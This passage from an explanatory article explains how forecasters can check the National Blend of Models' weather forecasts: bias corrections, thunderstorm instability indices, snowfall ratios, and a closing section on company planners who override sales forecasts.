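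The program fits smooth curves to the two sets of values. For temperature it uses the normal, or bell-shaped, curve, and the formula then simplifies to

corrected value = μₐ + (σₐ ÷ σₘ)(x − μₘ),

where μₘ and μₐ are the averages of the model and the analysis, and σₘ and σₐ are their standard deviations, which measure how widely the values spread.

### The first heat wave of the season

Both corrections work only if the model's recent errors still apply. Manikin and Rudack show a case in which they no longer did, during the season's first heat wave. The program was still correcting for errors from late winter and spring, so it raised forecasts that were already hot.

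To see how this happens, imagine a town in mid-May. Over the past 60 days the model's forecast highs averaged 60°F with a standard deviation of 10, while the analysis averaged 63°F with a standard deviation of 11. The model ran cold because it kept the ground too wet. Now hot, dry air is on its way, the ground has dried out in the model as well as in the fields, and the model correctly forecasts 95°F for day 5. If the program applies the formula over the full range of temperatures, it calculates

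63 + (11 ÷ 10)(95 − 60) = 101.5°F.

The difference between the averages accounts for 3 of the extra 6.5 degrees. The other 3.5 come from the wider spread of the analysis, which has a larger effect the further a forecast is from the average. Hardly any of the 60 days resembled the coming heat, so the program is extending a pattern from mild days to hotter weather. But 101.5°F is an ordinary summer temperature in many towns, and a forecaster can't tell from the figure alone where the extra degrees came from.

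A forecaster could catch the error by comparing the blend with the uncorrected models. If they all forecast between 93°F and 96°F, the correction must have added the rest. She could then compare the raw forecasts with measured temperatures in towns farther west that the hot air reached yesterday. If the raw forecasts were within a degree, she has good evidence that the spring correction no longer applies.

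Another solution is to learn from similar days instead of recent ones. In *Verification of Probabilistic Temperature Forecasts in the NWS Graphical Forecast Editor (GFE)*, Colin (2024) tested this at the Boise office by building a forecast's range of uncertainty from the errors of similar past forecasts. An office can check a forecast's probabilities by counting how often the median high temperature is warmer than the observed high, which should be half the time. From September 2022 to August 2023, the blend's median was warmer 54.99% of the time, compared with 52.06% for Colin's method. These figures cover all kinds of days, so they don't show how well the method handles a first heat wave.

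### Errors in the reference analysis

Errors in the analysis carry over into the blend. Manikin and Rudack write that odd features in the blend usually come from matching ones in the analysis. Suppose the analysis spreads a cool reading from a lakeshore station too far inland. Every model will then look too warm inland, and the program will cool them all. The corrected models will agree on a temperature that is too low, and scores based on the same analysis will make it look accurate.

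Comparing the blend with the analysis can't reveal this error, because the blend is calibrated to the analysis. The forecaster needs the original readings from an inland thermometer. If they have been several degrees warmer than the analysis on most recent afternoons, the blend is probably too cool there.

An odd-looking value is sometimes the better one. At airports and other sites with standard weather stations, the program corrects the blend towards the station's readings, but everywhere else it corrects towards the analysis. Where the two disagree, the map shows an isolated dot, which forecasters call a bullseye. Manikin and Rudack's example is a map of the chance that the day's high will stay below 0°F. Because the dot comes from a direct measurement, a forecaster should compare recent station readings with the analysis before smoothing it away to tidy the map, as the surrounding values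 may be the ones that need changing.

### Fixed weights where no good analysis exists

No analysis of visibility or the chance of rain is good enough to learn model weights from, so forecasters and researchers chose the weights themselves, as they did for snow accumulation. Manikin and Rudack call the choices "very subjective" and say the team is trying to improve them with measures of performance. The weights stay the same from run to run, even when a model has been wrong all week.

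Suppose a heavily weighted model has forecast fog at an airport on each of the past five mornings, and none has formed. The blend still shows poor visibility for tomorrow, and its value looks reasonable because it falls between the models' forecasts. To find the cause, the forecaster would need to open the individual models, identify the one lowering the visibility, and compare its last few forecasts with readings from the airport's visibility sensor.

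People also have to revise fixed weights when models are added or retired. WLRN's *NOAA shuts down longtime and at times controversial model* (2026) reports that the Rapid Refresh Forecast System has replaced the NAM, a model with a reputation for overpredicting storms. The blend's developers had planned to make the same replacement. The program can use the new model's recent errors to set its weight for temperature, but people must set its weight for snowfall with little history to judge it by.

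### Single values outside the blend's own range

Until 2026 the blend calculated its single "best" value separately from its probabilities, with different methods and weights, so the two could contradict each other. In one case that Manikin and Rudack show, the single value for total snowfall at 777 of 8,309 sites (about 9%) was higher than the blend's own 99th percentile, the amount with only a 1% chance of being exceeded.

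A rainfall map had a similar problem. It showed more than six inches over large areas, and more than ten in some, but the chance of exceeding five inches was below 50% everywhere. This could happen without an error if the map showed an average and a few ensemble members predicted very large totals, which would pull the average above the median. That can't reasonably explain a value above the 99th percentile.

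Twelve inches of snow is a plausible forecast on its own, and so is a range of two to nine. A forecaster who compares them will see that at least one is wrong, but she won't know which. She then has to check the snowfall in the individual models and the temperature and moisture behind it.

### Version 5.0 and its repairs

Version 5.0 went live on May 5, 2026, according to the Meteorological Development Laboratory's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026). It takes most single-value forecasts from the same distribution as the probabilities. For rain and winter weather, it instead uses the same weights for both. In the snowfall case, no site's single-value forecast was still above the 99th percentile.

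This makes the forecast less confusing but removes a warning sign. When the program calculated the two numbers separately, a large gap between them gave forecasters a reason to look closer. Now an error in a shared input will shift both together.

The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-24 Updated* (2026) lists the other main changes. For hourly temperature and humidity, quantile mapping replaced a running average of errors like the one the Weather Prediction Center had used. The blend also added two AI weather models as inputs for temperature, wind and rain, and gave high-resolution models more influence over the rain and snow forecasts.

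For wind, the old version used the average of the distribution, which tends to be too low in storms because the members place the strongest winds at different times and places. The new version uses past climate to choose a higher or lower percentile when that seems more likely to be right. It can do this more freely at longer ranges, where its forecasts of winds above 23 knots improved most. For hurricanes, the blend became more accurate by including the official wind forecast made by forecasters at the National Hurricane Center. In a 33-hour forecast for Hurricane Melissa, the old version's top wind was below 40 knots, although a hurricane by definition has winds of at least 64.

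Six weeks after the launch, the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-58* (2026) announced repairs to errors in the new version. One repair fixed the interpolation, or estimation of values between grid points, of the Craven-Wiedenfeld Aggregate Severe Parameter, an index of severe storm danger calculated from several other quantities. The repairs also added a missing time step to a text forecast and stopped the program from running its hurricane wind matching when there was no hurricane forecast to match.

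The index fault is the hardest of these to notice because no instrument measures the index. The error came in a later step, so every temperature and wind reading could agree with the input models while the index was wrong. To catch the error, a forecaster would have to recalculate the index at a few points from the quantities that go into it, or compare it with the same index from a single model. The notice gives no figure for how far off the values were or how many forecasts they affected.

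On July 28 the Weather Service made a further repair, this time to temperatures. Its *Service Change Notice 26-70* (2026) describes "anomalous" values for temperature and dew point (a measure of the moisture in the air), especially when the seasons change and near coasts and the Great Lakes. The program now gives less weight to older days and includes the current forecast in its sample. It also applies quantile mapping from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, rather than the 10th to the 90th. Outside the mapped range, it now makes a simple adjustment for average error instead of using a regression line.

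For the town in May, 95°F lies far beyond the 98th percentile. If the program adds only the average difference of three degrees, the forecast becomes 98°F instead of 101.5°F. That is still three degrees too hot, because the program is correcting for part of a spring error that has gone. Giving recent days more weight would help once the hot weather had lasted a while, but not much on its first day. In May the Laboratory had already planned to reduce such seasonal errors in version 5.1, due in the autumn.

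The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 21-27A* (2021) announced a repair to an earlier fault of this kind, unrealistically high chances of rain over northwest Mexico caused by the blend's quantile mapping. An institution that publishes a blend almost unedited therefore needs people who look for its faults and can get them repaired. Repairing the program can improve every later forecast, whereas an office that corrects its own grid leaves the error in place everywhere else. But the developers can repair only what someone reports, and local forecasters who stop studying days 4 to 7 will probably report less.

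### A river forecast centre's own correction

An office can also correct the blend by a fixed rule instead of editing it by hand. The Colorado Basin River Forecast Center uses temperature forecasts in its predictions of river flow, where a few degrees can decide how much mountain snow melts. CBRFC's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Temperature* describes how it compares the blend's forecasts for one day ahead with observations over the past 30 days and subtracts the average error:

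corrected temperature = blend temperature − average day-1 error.

The centre applies the same correction to every day of the forecast, up to ten days ahead. If the blend has been two degrees too warm at a mountain station, the centre lowers its forecast there by two degrees on all ten days. The centre measures the error that remains after the blend has made its own corrections, so it doesn't correct the same error twice, unlike the forecaster who added three degrees to a MOS value that already included them.

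From April to November 2018, the centre tested the method on more than 22,000 observations. The corrected blend had a smaller average error than the blend alone, MOS from the GFS, or the usual temperatures for the time of year. It also changed least from one run to the next. MOS generally did worst. Because it came from a single model run, its forecasts jumped from day to day, which made the predicted river flows jump too. In summer 2018 the centre made the corrected blend its official starting point.

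The correction's simplicity limits it. A model's error on day 1 may differ from its error on day 8, and a 30-day average will lag behind a sudden change of season. For a month after an upgrade such as version 5.0, the average also includes errors from the old version. But the centre saves both the blend's forecasts and the corrected ones, so it can measure whether its change helped. An office can learn much less from a forecaster who lowers a temperature by feel and doesn't record why.

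## Thunderstorm indices and snowfall totals

In June 2026, programmers had to repair a severe-storm index in the National Blend of Models. That index is a derived quantity, as are the energy available to a thunderstorm and the depth of forecast snowfall. The last two are simple enough to work through by hand.

### The energy in a rising parcel of air

Thunderstorms grow when air from near the ground rises and stays warmer, and so lighter, than the air around it. To estimate how strongly it will rise, meteorologists imagine lifting a small parcel of air. The parcel cools by nearly 10°C per kilometre until its water vapour starts to condense, at the base of the cloud. Condensation releases heat, so the parcel cools more slowly after that. At some height it may become warmer than its surroundings and keep rising by itself.

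Convective available potential energy, or CAPE, is the energy that each kilogram of the parcel can gain from that height upward:

CAPE = g ∫ [(Tₚ − Tₑ) ÷ Tₑ] dz, from the level of free convection to the equilibrium level.

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), Tₚ is the parcel's temperature, Tₑ is the temperature of the surrounding air at the same height, and dz is a thin slice of height. Both temperatures are in kelvin and include a small adjustment for moisture. The level of free convection is where the parcel first becomes warmer than its surroundings, and the equilibrium level is where it stops being warmer. The integral adds up the parcel's relative warmth over the slices between these levels, in joules per kilogram (J/kg).

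The Storm Prediction Center (SPC) is the US Weather Service's national office for severe thunderstorms. Its forecasters often call CAPE below 1,000 J/kg weak instability, 1,000 to 2,500 moderate, 2,500 to 4,000 strong, and anything higher extreme (Thompson, *Explanation of SPC Severe Weather Parameters*). If all of this energy went into upward motion, a parcel with 2,000 J/kg would reach √(2 × 2,000), or about 63 metres per second. Real updrafts are usually slower because the parcel mixes with drier air and the water it carries weighs it down.

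A small temperature error makes a large difference to CAPE. Suppose a model makes the parcel 1 K (1°C) too warm compared with its surroundings through a layer 10 km deep, with an average temperature of 260 K. The error in CAPE is

9.81 × 10,000 × (1 ÷ 260) ≈ 380 J/kg.

The same temperature error makes the forecast 13% too high if the true value is 3,000 J/kg and 76% too high if it is 500 J/kg.

Moisture near the ground matters even more than this suggests. Forecasters usually measure it by the dewpoint, the temperature to which air must cool before its vapour condenses. When the dewpoint is in the mid-60s Fahrenheit, an error of 2°F changes the parcel's water vapour by about one gram per kilogram. Condensing one gram releases about 2,500 joules, enough to keep the parcel roughly 1 to 2°C warmer through most of the cloud. By the arithmetic above, that warming adds several hundred J/kg of instability,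 so a dewpoint that is 2°F too low can make moderate instability look weak on the map.

### A false dry layer over Virginia

On April 28, 2008, a tornado caused severe damage in Suffolk, Virginia. In a blog post the next day, *4/28/08 Virginia tornadoes*, Davies (2008) examined a temperature and moisture profile for Suffolk at about the time of the tornado. The profile came from the RUC, a short-range US model since retired, and had a layer of dry air near the ground. Another model's profile for Suffolk two hours earlier had no such layer, and Davies judged the dry air to be an error.

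When Davies put more realistic moisture into the profile, he found that the original had about 50% less CAPE than the corrected one. The Storm Prediction Center based its maps on the RUC, and its tornado index map showed no danger around Suffolk. Davies thought the faulty maps might help explain why the Center was slow to issue a tornado watch, which tells people that tornadoes are possible over a wide area. Local offices were already issuing warnings for particular storms.

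Davies chose the corrected moisture himself and didn't interview the forecasters, so his explanation for the late watch is a guess. But he had seen the same error in the RUC when moist air returned quickly from the south, with an extreme example in an Illinois tornado outbreak in 2004. The RUC's successor, the RAP, had a similar problem. Laflin (2013), in *Verification of RAP Model Soundings in Preconvective Environments*, reported that the RAP's forecasts in spring 2012 had too little low-level moisture and CAPE at six places on the Great Plains.

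This is an omission error, like those pilots make when no alert sounds. A forecaster who looks only where the index is high will not look at Suffolk. The surface dewpoints could have shown her that the air was moister than in the model, but she would have needed a reason to compare them with the model's values.

### One balloon, several values of CAPE

Even a perfect temperature profile has no single CAPE value, because CAPE depends on which parcel of air the computer lifts. Surface-based CAPE uses air from ground level. Mixed-layer CAPE uses the average of the lowest layer, commonly about a kilometre deep. Most-unstable CAPE uses whichever parcel in the lower atmosphere gives the largest value, so it can show the potential for storms at night, when the ground has cooled but warm, moist air remains above it.

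Bunkers, Klimowski and Zeitler, in *The Importance of Parcel Choice and the Measure of Vertical Wind Shear*, compared surface-based and mixed-layer values in balloon soundings (profiles of temperature, moisture and wind) from 1948 to 2000. At four sites in the central and southern Plains, surface-based CAPE was typically two to three times mixed-layer CAPE. At four sites farther north, it was four to eight times as large in summer, because the moist layer there is often shallow and averaging it with the drier air above leaves a much drier parcel.

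The choice of parcel can change what kind of storm a forecaster expects. In Bunkers and colleagues' example, one sounding gives 4,500 J/kg for the surface parcel and 1,500 J/kg for the mixed parcel. Dividing each by the same measure of wind change with height gives ratios of 64 and 21. A forecaster would expect clusters of ordinary storms from a ratio of 64, but supercells from a ratio of 21. Supercells are long-lived storms with a rotating updraft, and they produce most strong tornadoes.

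Nobody has settled which parcel is best for every purpose. Thompson wrote, "we just don't know!", though he noted that measured afternoon cloud heights fit the mixed parcel best. Bunkers and colleagues also preferred the mixed parcel for storms that draw on surface air, partly because much of the research behind forecasters' thresholds had used it. A threshold from a study of mixed parcels means little when applied to a map of surface-based CAPE.

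Software can also leave out the virtual temperature correction, the moisture adjustment mentioned above. Water vapour is lighter than dry air, so a moist parcel is a little more buoyant than its temperature alone suggests. The virtual temperature allows for this:

Tᵥ = T × (1 + 0.61r),

where r is the mass of water vapour per unit mass of dry air. The rising parcel usually holds more vapour than its surroundings, so leaving out the correction tends to make CAPE too low. Charles Doswell, the severe-storm researcher who worried about forecasters without models, and Erik Rasmussen examined the omission in 1994. As Bunkers and colleagues note in citing that work, it matters most when CAPE is small.

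If a parcel holds 3 g/kg more water vapour than the surrounding air through a layer 3 km deep, at about 285 K, the virtual temperature correction increases its relative warmth by 0.61 × 0.003 × 285, or about 0.5 K. This adds roughly 54 J/kg to the calculated CAPE. Omitting the correction would lower a true value of 3,000 J/kg by only about 2%, but a true value of 150 J/kg by more than a third.

According to National Weather Service training material, the sounding display on forecasters' workstations and a program called BUFKIT left out the correction, while another program, NSHARP, included it. The Storm Prediction Center has applied the correction to CAPE but not to the energy needed to start a storm, where experience suggested that the uncorrected figure worked better.

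A new model can also bring a new formula. Brown (2012), in *RUC CAPE vs. RAP CAPE*, explained to colleagues at the US weather agency why the two models gave different values for identical air. The RUC's method, unlike the RAP's, made an approximation about pressure inside the parcel that exaggerated CAPE when it was already large, and it left out the virtual correction. The RAP's values were therefore lower on the most unstable days and often higher on moderate ones, and Brown doubted that forecasters would see as many values above 6,000 J/kg as before. A forecaster who had learned to treat 5,000 J/kg as a warning sign would have had to learn a new threshold for the same weather.

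Poole's thread *What's wrong with Indices and Parameters?*, on a storm-chasing forum, shows how confusing this is in practice. One user complained that the Storm Prediction Center's map showed 2,500 J/kg of CAPE over central Mississippi when a balloon at Jackson had measured only 900. Another replied that the Center's own page listed 1,711 for the surface parcel and 1,268 for the mixed parcel from the same balloon, and that the map was in the right range near Jackson. The first user recalled that his figure had come from a different website, which probably calculated CAPE differently.

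### A tornado index that multiplies its inputs

CAPE measures only one of the conditions that favour a tornado, so forecasters combine it with others. The significant tornado parameter, the index on Davies's blank map, multiplies four terms. In the version that Thompson describes, it is

STP = (CAPE ÷ 1,500) × [(2,000 − cloud base) ÷ 1,500] × (helicity ÷ 150) × (shear ÷ 20).

CAPE here is the mixed-layer value. The cloud base is in metres, and a lower base gives a higher score. Helicity measures how readily the low-level winds can make an updraft rotate. Shear is the change in wind, in metres per second, between the air entering the storm and the air around its middle. Dividing each input by a reference value removes the units and puts the inputs on a similar scale. Thompson writes that in a large sample of storm environments, most supercells that produced significant tornadoes had scores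 above 1 and most that produced none had scores below 1.

Multiplying the terms also compounds their errors. If each of the four terms is 20% too high, the index is 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, times its true value, and if each is 20% too low, the index is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of its true value. A forecaster might accept a 20% error in one input, but together these errors can move the index from well below 1 to well above it.

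The terms are often wrong in the same direction because they share an input. Suppose the true CAPE is 1,500 J/kg, the cloud base is at 1,000 metres, and the two wind terms are both 1, so the index is 0.67. Now suppose the dewpoint of the model's lowest air is 2°C too low, and this halves the CAPE. The drier air also has to rise about 250 metres farther before its vapour condenses, which cuts the cloud-base term from 0.67 to 0.5. The index falls to 0.25, although only the dewpoint was wrong.

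The same mistake can also affect the helicity term, which the Center calculates from the layer where a lifted parcel would have at least 100 J/kg of CAPE and limited resistance to rising. If the model's low-level air is too dry to meet those conditions, the layer can shrink or vanish. That could explain why the map showed nothing for Suffolk, since halving the CAPE would only have halved the index. Davies doesn't give the separate terms, so this is only a possibility.

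Errors in an index's terms can also cancel. *SPC Mesoscale Analysis Compared to Field-Project Soundings* (2022) compared the Center's analysis with 257 balloon soundings launched near supercells during research projects. The analysis underestimated low-level wind shear because it had too few levels near the ground. If one term is 20% too low and another is 25% too high, the index comes out right, and a forecaster who sees it verify will trust both inputs too much.

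One value of the index can describe very different days:

| | Hot afternoon | Mild, windy evening |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 3,000 J/kg (term: 2.0) | 750 J/kg (term: 0.5) |
| Cloud base | 1,250 m (0.5) | 500 m (1.0) |
| Helicity | 150 m²/s² (1.0) | 300 m²/s² (2.0) |
| Shear | 20 m/s (1.0) | 20 m/s (1.0) |
| Index | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two days need different checks. If the model's parcel is 1 K too warm throughout, correcting it removes about 380 J/kg, which lowers the index to 0.87 for the hot afternoon and 0.49 for the evening. The forecaster should worry far more about the temperature profile in the evening case, but she can't tell that from a map that shows both places in the same colour.

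The reference values change too. The version published in 2003 divided CAPE by 1,000 and helicity by 100, while the later version divides them by 1,500 and 150. For an atmosphere with CAPE of 1,500 J/kg, a cloud base at 1,000 metres, helicity of 150 and shear of 20, the old formula gives 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1, and the later one gives 0.67, which is below it. This example uses the same helicity and shear values in both formulas, although the later version measures them over different layers.

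### Present conditions and future weather

The most detailed criticism of such numbers came from Doswell and Schultz (2006), in *On the Use of Indices and Parameters in Forecasting Severe Storms*. They sorted what they called diagnostic variables, meaning quantities that describe the atmosphere at one moment, into five classes:

- observed variables, such as temperature, pressure and wind;
- simple calculated variables, such as the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air, which follow from observations by a physical formula;
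- derivatives and integrals, such as the rate at which pressure is falling or winds are converging;
- combined variables, such as CAPE, which bring together several of these quantities;
- indices, some of which have a physical basis while others are more or less arbitrary combinations.

The more calculation separates a number from an instrument reading, the more assumptions it contains, but the classes don't simply run from reliable to unreliable. Derivatives magnify errors because they depend on small differences between readings. If winds are known only to within 2 metres per second and stations are 100 km apart, the calculated convergence is uncertain by 2 × 10⁻⁵ per second, which can be as large as the convergence itself. CAPE sums contributions from many levels, so an isolated bad reading higher up affects it less, but the total doesn't show at what heights the energy is found. Doswell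 and Schultz show soundings from Bismarck, North Dakota, and Slidell, Louisiana, with almost the same CAPE at very different heights.

An index that uses only a few levels can miss conditions at other levels. The Showalter index, from 1947, compares the air about 5.5 km up with a parcel lifted from about 1.5 km. On the morning of June 9, 1972, the moist air over Rapid City, South Dakota, ended just below the lower level, so the index, though calculated correctly, showed little or no chance of thunderstorms. That evening a devastating flash flood hit the area. Anyone who opened the sounding could have seen the moist layer.

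Their main argument is that CAPE can change within hours. CAPE is large where moist air near the ground lies beneath air that cools quickly with height, and different winds may bring these two layers together during the day. At noon the moist air may still be 200 miles to the south of a town, and CAPE there may be zero. That value is correct for noon but is not evidence that CAPE will be zero at 6 p.m. A forecaster can get a 6 p.m. value from a weather model, but its accuracy depends on how well the model predicts the moisture's movement.

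Doswell and Schultz want proof that a variable can forecast later weather before anyone uses its present value to do so. A developer should choose a threshold, count hits, misses, false alarms and correct forecasts of no storm, and compare the results with a standard method such as MOS. The same threshold should then work on new cases, and the developer should report its accuracy 12, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead. Tests that include only stormy days can't show whether the variable separates them from quiet days. Doswell and Schultz cite a study of California tornadoes in which CAPE was of little value, but the change of wind in the lowest kilometre distinguished tornado cases from others.

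They also object to multiplying terms without a physical reason. Even if CAPE and helicity were all that mattered for tornadoes, the dangerous combinations might form an irregular region on a graph of one against the other. A forecaster with the graph could use the region's exact shape, but multiplying the two values into a single number loses that shape. They accept, however, that forecasters should use an arbitrary index if it passes the tests and no physically based one does better.

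### The reply from index users and later tests

Thompson, who helped develop the tornado index, reviewed the paper, and the journal printed his objections with it. He knew of no attempt to forecast afternoon tornadoes from morning values of the index. He said forecasters examine the ingredients separately early in the day, consider how each will change, and use the index later to see where they overlap. An index of 4 doesn't mean that tornadoes will be twice as strong as with an index of 2. He also said that the paper contained no documented case of the alleged misuse, and that forecasters under time pressure need some way to decide where to look.

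Doswell and Schultz admitted that they had no formal evidence and were relying on what they had seen while training forecasters. Both sides of the dispute about how often forecasters misuse indices therefore rely on personal impressions. Rasmussen, another reviewer, agreed that the criticism was needed but thought that even a crude product was useful for finding the important places. On the forum, a user who had called an earlier essay by Doswell an attack on a straw man reread it and partly withdrew the charge, but still meant to keep using the indices.

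Thompson's defence works best when the index is high, because a high value leads the forecaster to examine the ingredients at that location. Suffolk is a problem for the defence because a false zero leads her to look elsewhere before she has checked the ingredients there.

Later tests supported both sides in part. *Associating Magnitudes of Severe Weather Diagnostic Variables with Severe Event Probabilities*, by Shafer, Stanford and colleagues, including Doswell, compared four indices with storm reports across the United States from 2001 to 2010. Higher values went with a higher probability of severe weather. When the supercell index, which is related to the tornado index, was extremely high (near 50), the probability of any severe report nearby within 12 hours was above 60%. The probability of a tornado report was only between 10% and 20%, so a tornado at any one place was still unlikely.

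The indices hardly differed in skill. For the more likely events, their Heidke scores generally differed by less than 0.05, and most differences were not statistically significant. In earlier work by the same group, the indices were strongly correlated, above 0.8. They share much of their data and many of their ingredients, so a forecaster who sees three of them indicate thunderstorms over the same county learns little more than she would from one.

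For periods of six hours or more, that study used the highest index value reached during the period, which nobody could have known at the start, so it doesn't show how well a current value predicts later storms. *Evaluation of Severe Weather Diagnostic Variables as Forecast Parameters*, a 2013 conference presentation by Shafer, Stanford and colleagues, tested present values against later storms. In its preliminary results, several variables had some skill up to six hours ahead, but the probability of severe weather associated with a given value fell rapidly as the delay grew. Forecasters can therefore use a current index for the next few hours, but they shouldn't interpret a value at breakfast the same way as that value at 5 p.m.

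### What to open behind a storm index

Doswell and Schultz argue that no single number can replace looking at the sounding, where an experienced forecaster will notice an obvious error or an odd layer. For the tornado index, she can begin by displaying the four terms separately and finding the one that accounts for the high or low value. She then needs evidence about its inputs:

| Term | Inputs that may be wrong | What to open |
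|---|---|---|
| CAPE | Low-level moisture, temperature aloft | Nearest sounding, surface dewpoints |
| Cloud base | Surface temperature and dewpoint | Station readings, measured cloud heights |
| Helicity | Winds in the lowest kilometre, expected storm motion | Balloon or radar wind profile |
| Shear | Winds several kilometres up | Sounding, aircraft reports |

Surface stations report far more often than balloons, so by mid-afternoon they are usually the quickest check on a morning sounding or a model profile. If the model's dewpoint at Suffolk is 58°F and nearby stations report 64°F, the forecaster can put 64°F into the profile and recalculate. She should first make sure that the moist air isn't confined to a shallow layer near the ground, which would inflate surface-based CAPE.

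Satellites can help between balloon sites. NSSL's *The most common mesoanalysis tool is the SPC (RAP) Mesoanalysis Page* describes a forecaster checking how fast temperature fell with height in the middle of the atmosphere over Virginia. The Center's map showed 7.5 to 8.4°C per kilometre, and a satellite sounding from less than an hour earlier showed 7.9. The agreement supported the map on that one ingredient but gave no evidence about moisture near the ground, which a forecaster would have needed to check at Suffolk.

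### Snowfall as liquid times a ratio

Snowfall totals have only two terms, the liquid water and the snow-to-liquid ratio, but the same weakness. A forecast of 1.2 inches of water can become

- 7.2 inches of snow at a ratio of 6,
- 12 inches at a ratio of 10,
- 18 inches at a ratio of 15.

A road crew would prepare differently for each of these storms, although the forecast amount of water is the same. The errors multiply, as they do in the tornado index. If the water and the ratio are both 20% too high, the snow depth is 44% too high.

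The snow-to-liquid ratio depends on how much air the snow traps. Large, branched crystals pile up loosely and can give a ratio of 15 or more, particularly when the cloud is moist at around −15°C, where they grow best. Strong wind breaks the branches and packs the pieces together. Snow that falls through air close to freezing is wet and dense, and its ratio may be 6 or lower. These conditions can change within a storm, so a ratio that is right on average may be wrong during the heaviest hours.

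Many snowfall maps use a fixed snow-to-liquid ratio of 10 everywhere, so they show the liquid equivalent of frozen precipitation multiplied by ten. This is easy to understand and often tolerable as an average. But it makes forecasts too low for cold, fluffy snow and too high for wet snow, and the errors don't cancel for a town that gets only one kind of snow.

Sleet causes a larger error. When a snowflake falls through a warm layer, it can melt and then freeze again into a pellet of ice before it reaches the ground. An inch of water that falls as sleet makes only about two or three inches on the ground. Suppose half of the 1.2 inches falls as snow at a ratio of 10 and half as sleet at 2.5. The total is

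(0.6 × 10) + (0.6 × 2.5) = 7.5 inches.

A program that treats all frozen precipitation as snow and multiplies its water depth by ten still shows 12 inches. The predictions of how much water would fall and that it would fall frozen were both right. If the warm air reaches the ground, some of the water falls as rain and adds no depth.

Snow can fall all day with a ratio of 10 in the air and leave only a few inches on a warm road, because the first snow melts on contact and the later snow settles under its own weight. A forecast that is correct for the amount that falls may therefore be too high for the depth measured on the ground. Grass, roads and a cleared measuring board can all give different depths, so a forecaster needs to know which one her users care about.

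### New York's missing foot of snow

The storm of March 14, 2017, in the northeastern United States is a well-known failure of this kind. The day before, the National Weather Service forecast well over a foot of snow for New York City, but Central Park measured 7.6 inches. The storm had plenty of water, but warm air aloft turned much of the city's snow into sleet, which doesn't pile up as deeply as snow. Places farther inland stayed cold enough for snow, and Binghamton in upstate New York got more than 30 inches.

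Forecasters told reporters after the storm that they had seen evidence beforehand that snowfall totals in the large coastal cities might fall short of the forecast. They kept the higher figures, partly because they feared that a late change would confuse people and make them take a dangerous storm less seriously.

The forecasters knew of the contrary evidence and had a reason for not acting on it, so it would be wrong to count this as plain automation bias. Their snowfall figure is still hard to defend as a forecast of depth. They could have lowered it and explained that sleet would make travel dangerous anyway. The figure alone could not convey that danger, because a lower number looks like a milder storm even when the same amount of water is falling as ice.

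### What to open behind a snowfall total

A forecaster can find the snow-to-liquid ratio by dividing the snowfall map by the map of liquid water. For example, 12 inches of snow from 1.2 inches of water is a ratio of 10. If the ratio is 10 at both a cold mountain station and a mild coastal one, the program probably used a fixed ratio, and she has reason to distrust the snowfall total in both places. Some programs convert only the water forecast to fall as snow, so she needs to divide by that amount instead of the total precipitation.

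Next she checks the temperature profile, which affects both the type of precipitation and how it accumulates. She looks for any layer above 0°C, as in the earlier snowstorm example, and checks the temperature in the part of the cloud where most of the snow forms. A balloon or aircraft reading can confirm either. If the whole profile is only just below freezing, sleet is unlikely, but a snow-to-liquid ratio of 10 is probably still too high.

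She checks the liquid amount separately, because lowering the snow-to-liquid ratio doesn't correct an error in the water. Radar and rain gauges upwind can show whether the storm is producing as much water as the model forecast, though gauges catch too little snow in strong wind. If she lowers the ratio from 10 to 6, the snowfall forecast drops from 12 inches to 7.2, but if the storm brings only 0.8 inches of water instead of the forecast 1.2, only 4.8 inches of snow will fall at that ratio.

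The forecaster can then test both parts against surface observations. Suppose an observer in a town upwind measures three inches of new snow, melts a sample and gets half an inch of water, a ratio of 6. If the forecaster's town has a similar temperature profile, 7.2 inches is a better forecast than 12. If her town is several degrees colder through the whole depth of the cloud, the measurement is much less useful, and she may be wrong to copy the ratio. The blend's fixed weights for snowfall don't adjust to such a report, so someone has to decide whether it applies.

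## Company planners who adjust sales forecasts

A company that sells hundreds of products needs a sales forecast for each one so that it can order materials, plan production and stock its warehouses. Software makes the first forecast, usually from past sales alone. A demand planner then reviews the forecasts, often with colleagues from sales, marketing and production, and overrides some of them. Researchers can later compare both the software's forecasts and the planner's with actual sales. Planners more often make the mistake of changing forecasts that were already good enough than of leaving bad ones unchanged.

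### Overrides at four companies

The best-known study of this routine is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which covered more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the detailed figures:

| Company | Forecasts | Share that planners changed |
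|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals, monthly | 5,165 | 63% |
| Food, monthly | 2,360 | 92% |
| Household products, monthly | 2,803 | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group, weekly | 12,400 | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group, weekly | 43,340 | 8% |

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that planners changed only 19% of all the forecasts studied. That figure is low because most of the data came from a retailer whose four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week and couldn't have reviewed them all. The three manufacturers changed about 70% of theirs. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

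The researchers measured each error as a percentage of actual sales and left out the most extreme 2% when averaging. The table gives the errors for the forecasts that planners changed, before and after the change.

| Change | Average error, software | Average error, planner | Median error, software | Median error, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
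| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Planners' downward changes made forecasts more accurate at every company. At the manufacturers, upward changes reduced the median error but increased the average error, because a few of them made forecasts much worse. Overall, the manufacturers' changes cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points.

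If the manufacturers had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been about 9 points instead of 3.6. That is an average over all the forecasts that planners had changed, including those that would now keep the software's figure. Fildes and Goodwin write that the improvement would have been over 20 points, but that is the average gain on the downward changes alone.

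The retailer's results look worse than they were because its forecasters often raised a figure to the level of stock that would cover all but the most extreme demand, say from 500 units to 550, and called the result a forecast. Comparing that number with actual sales is unfair to them. The practice was still risky, because a colleague could mistake the higher number for expected sales, and nobody had worked out how much spare stock was worth holding.

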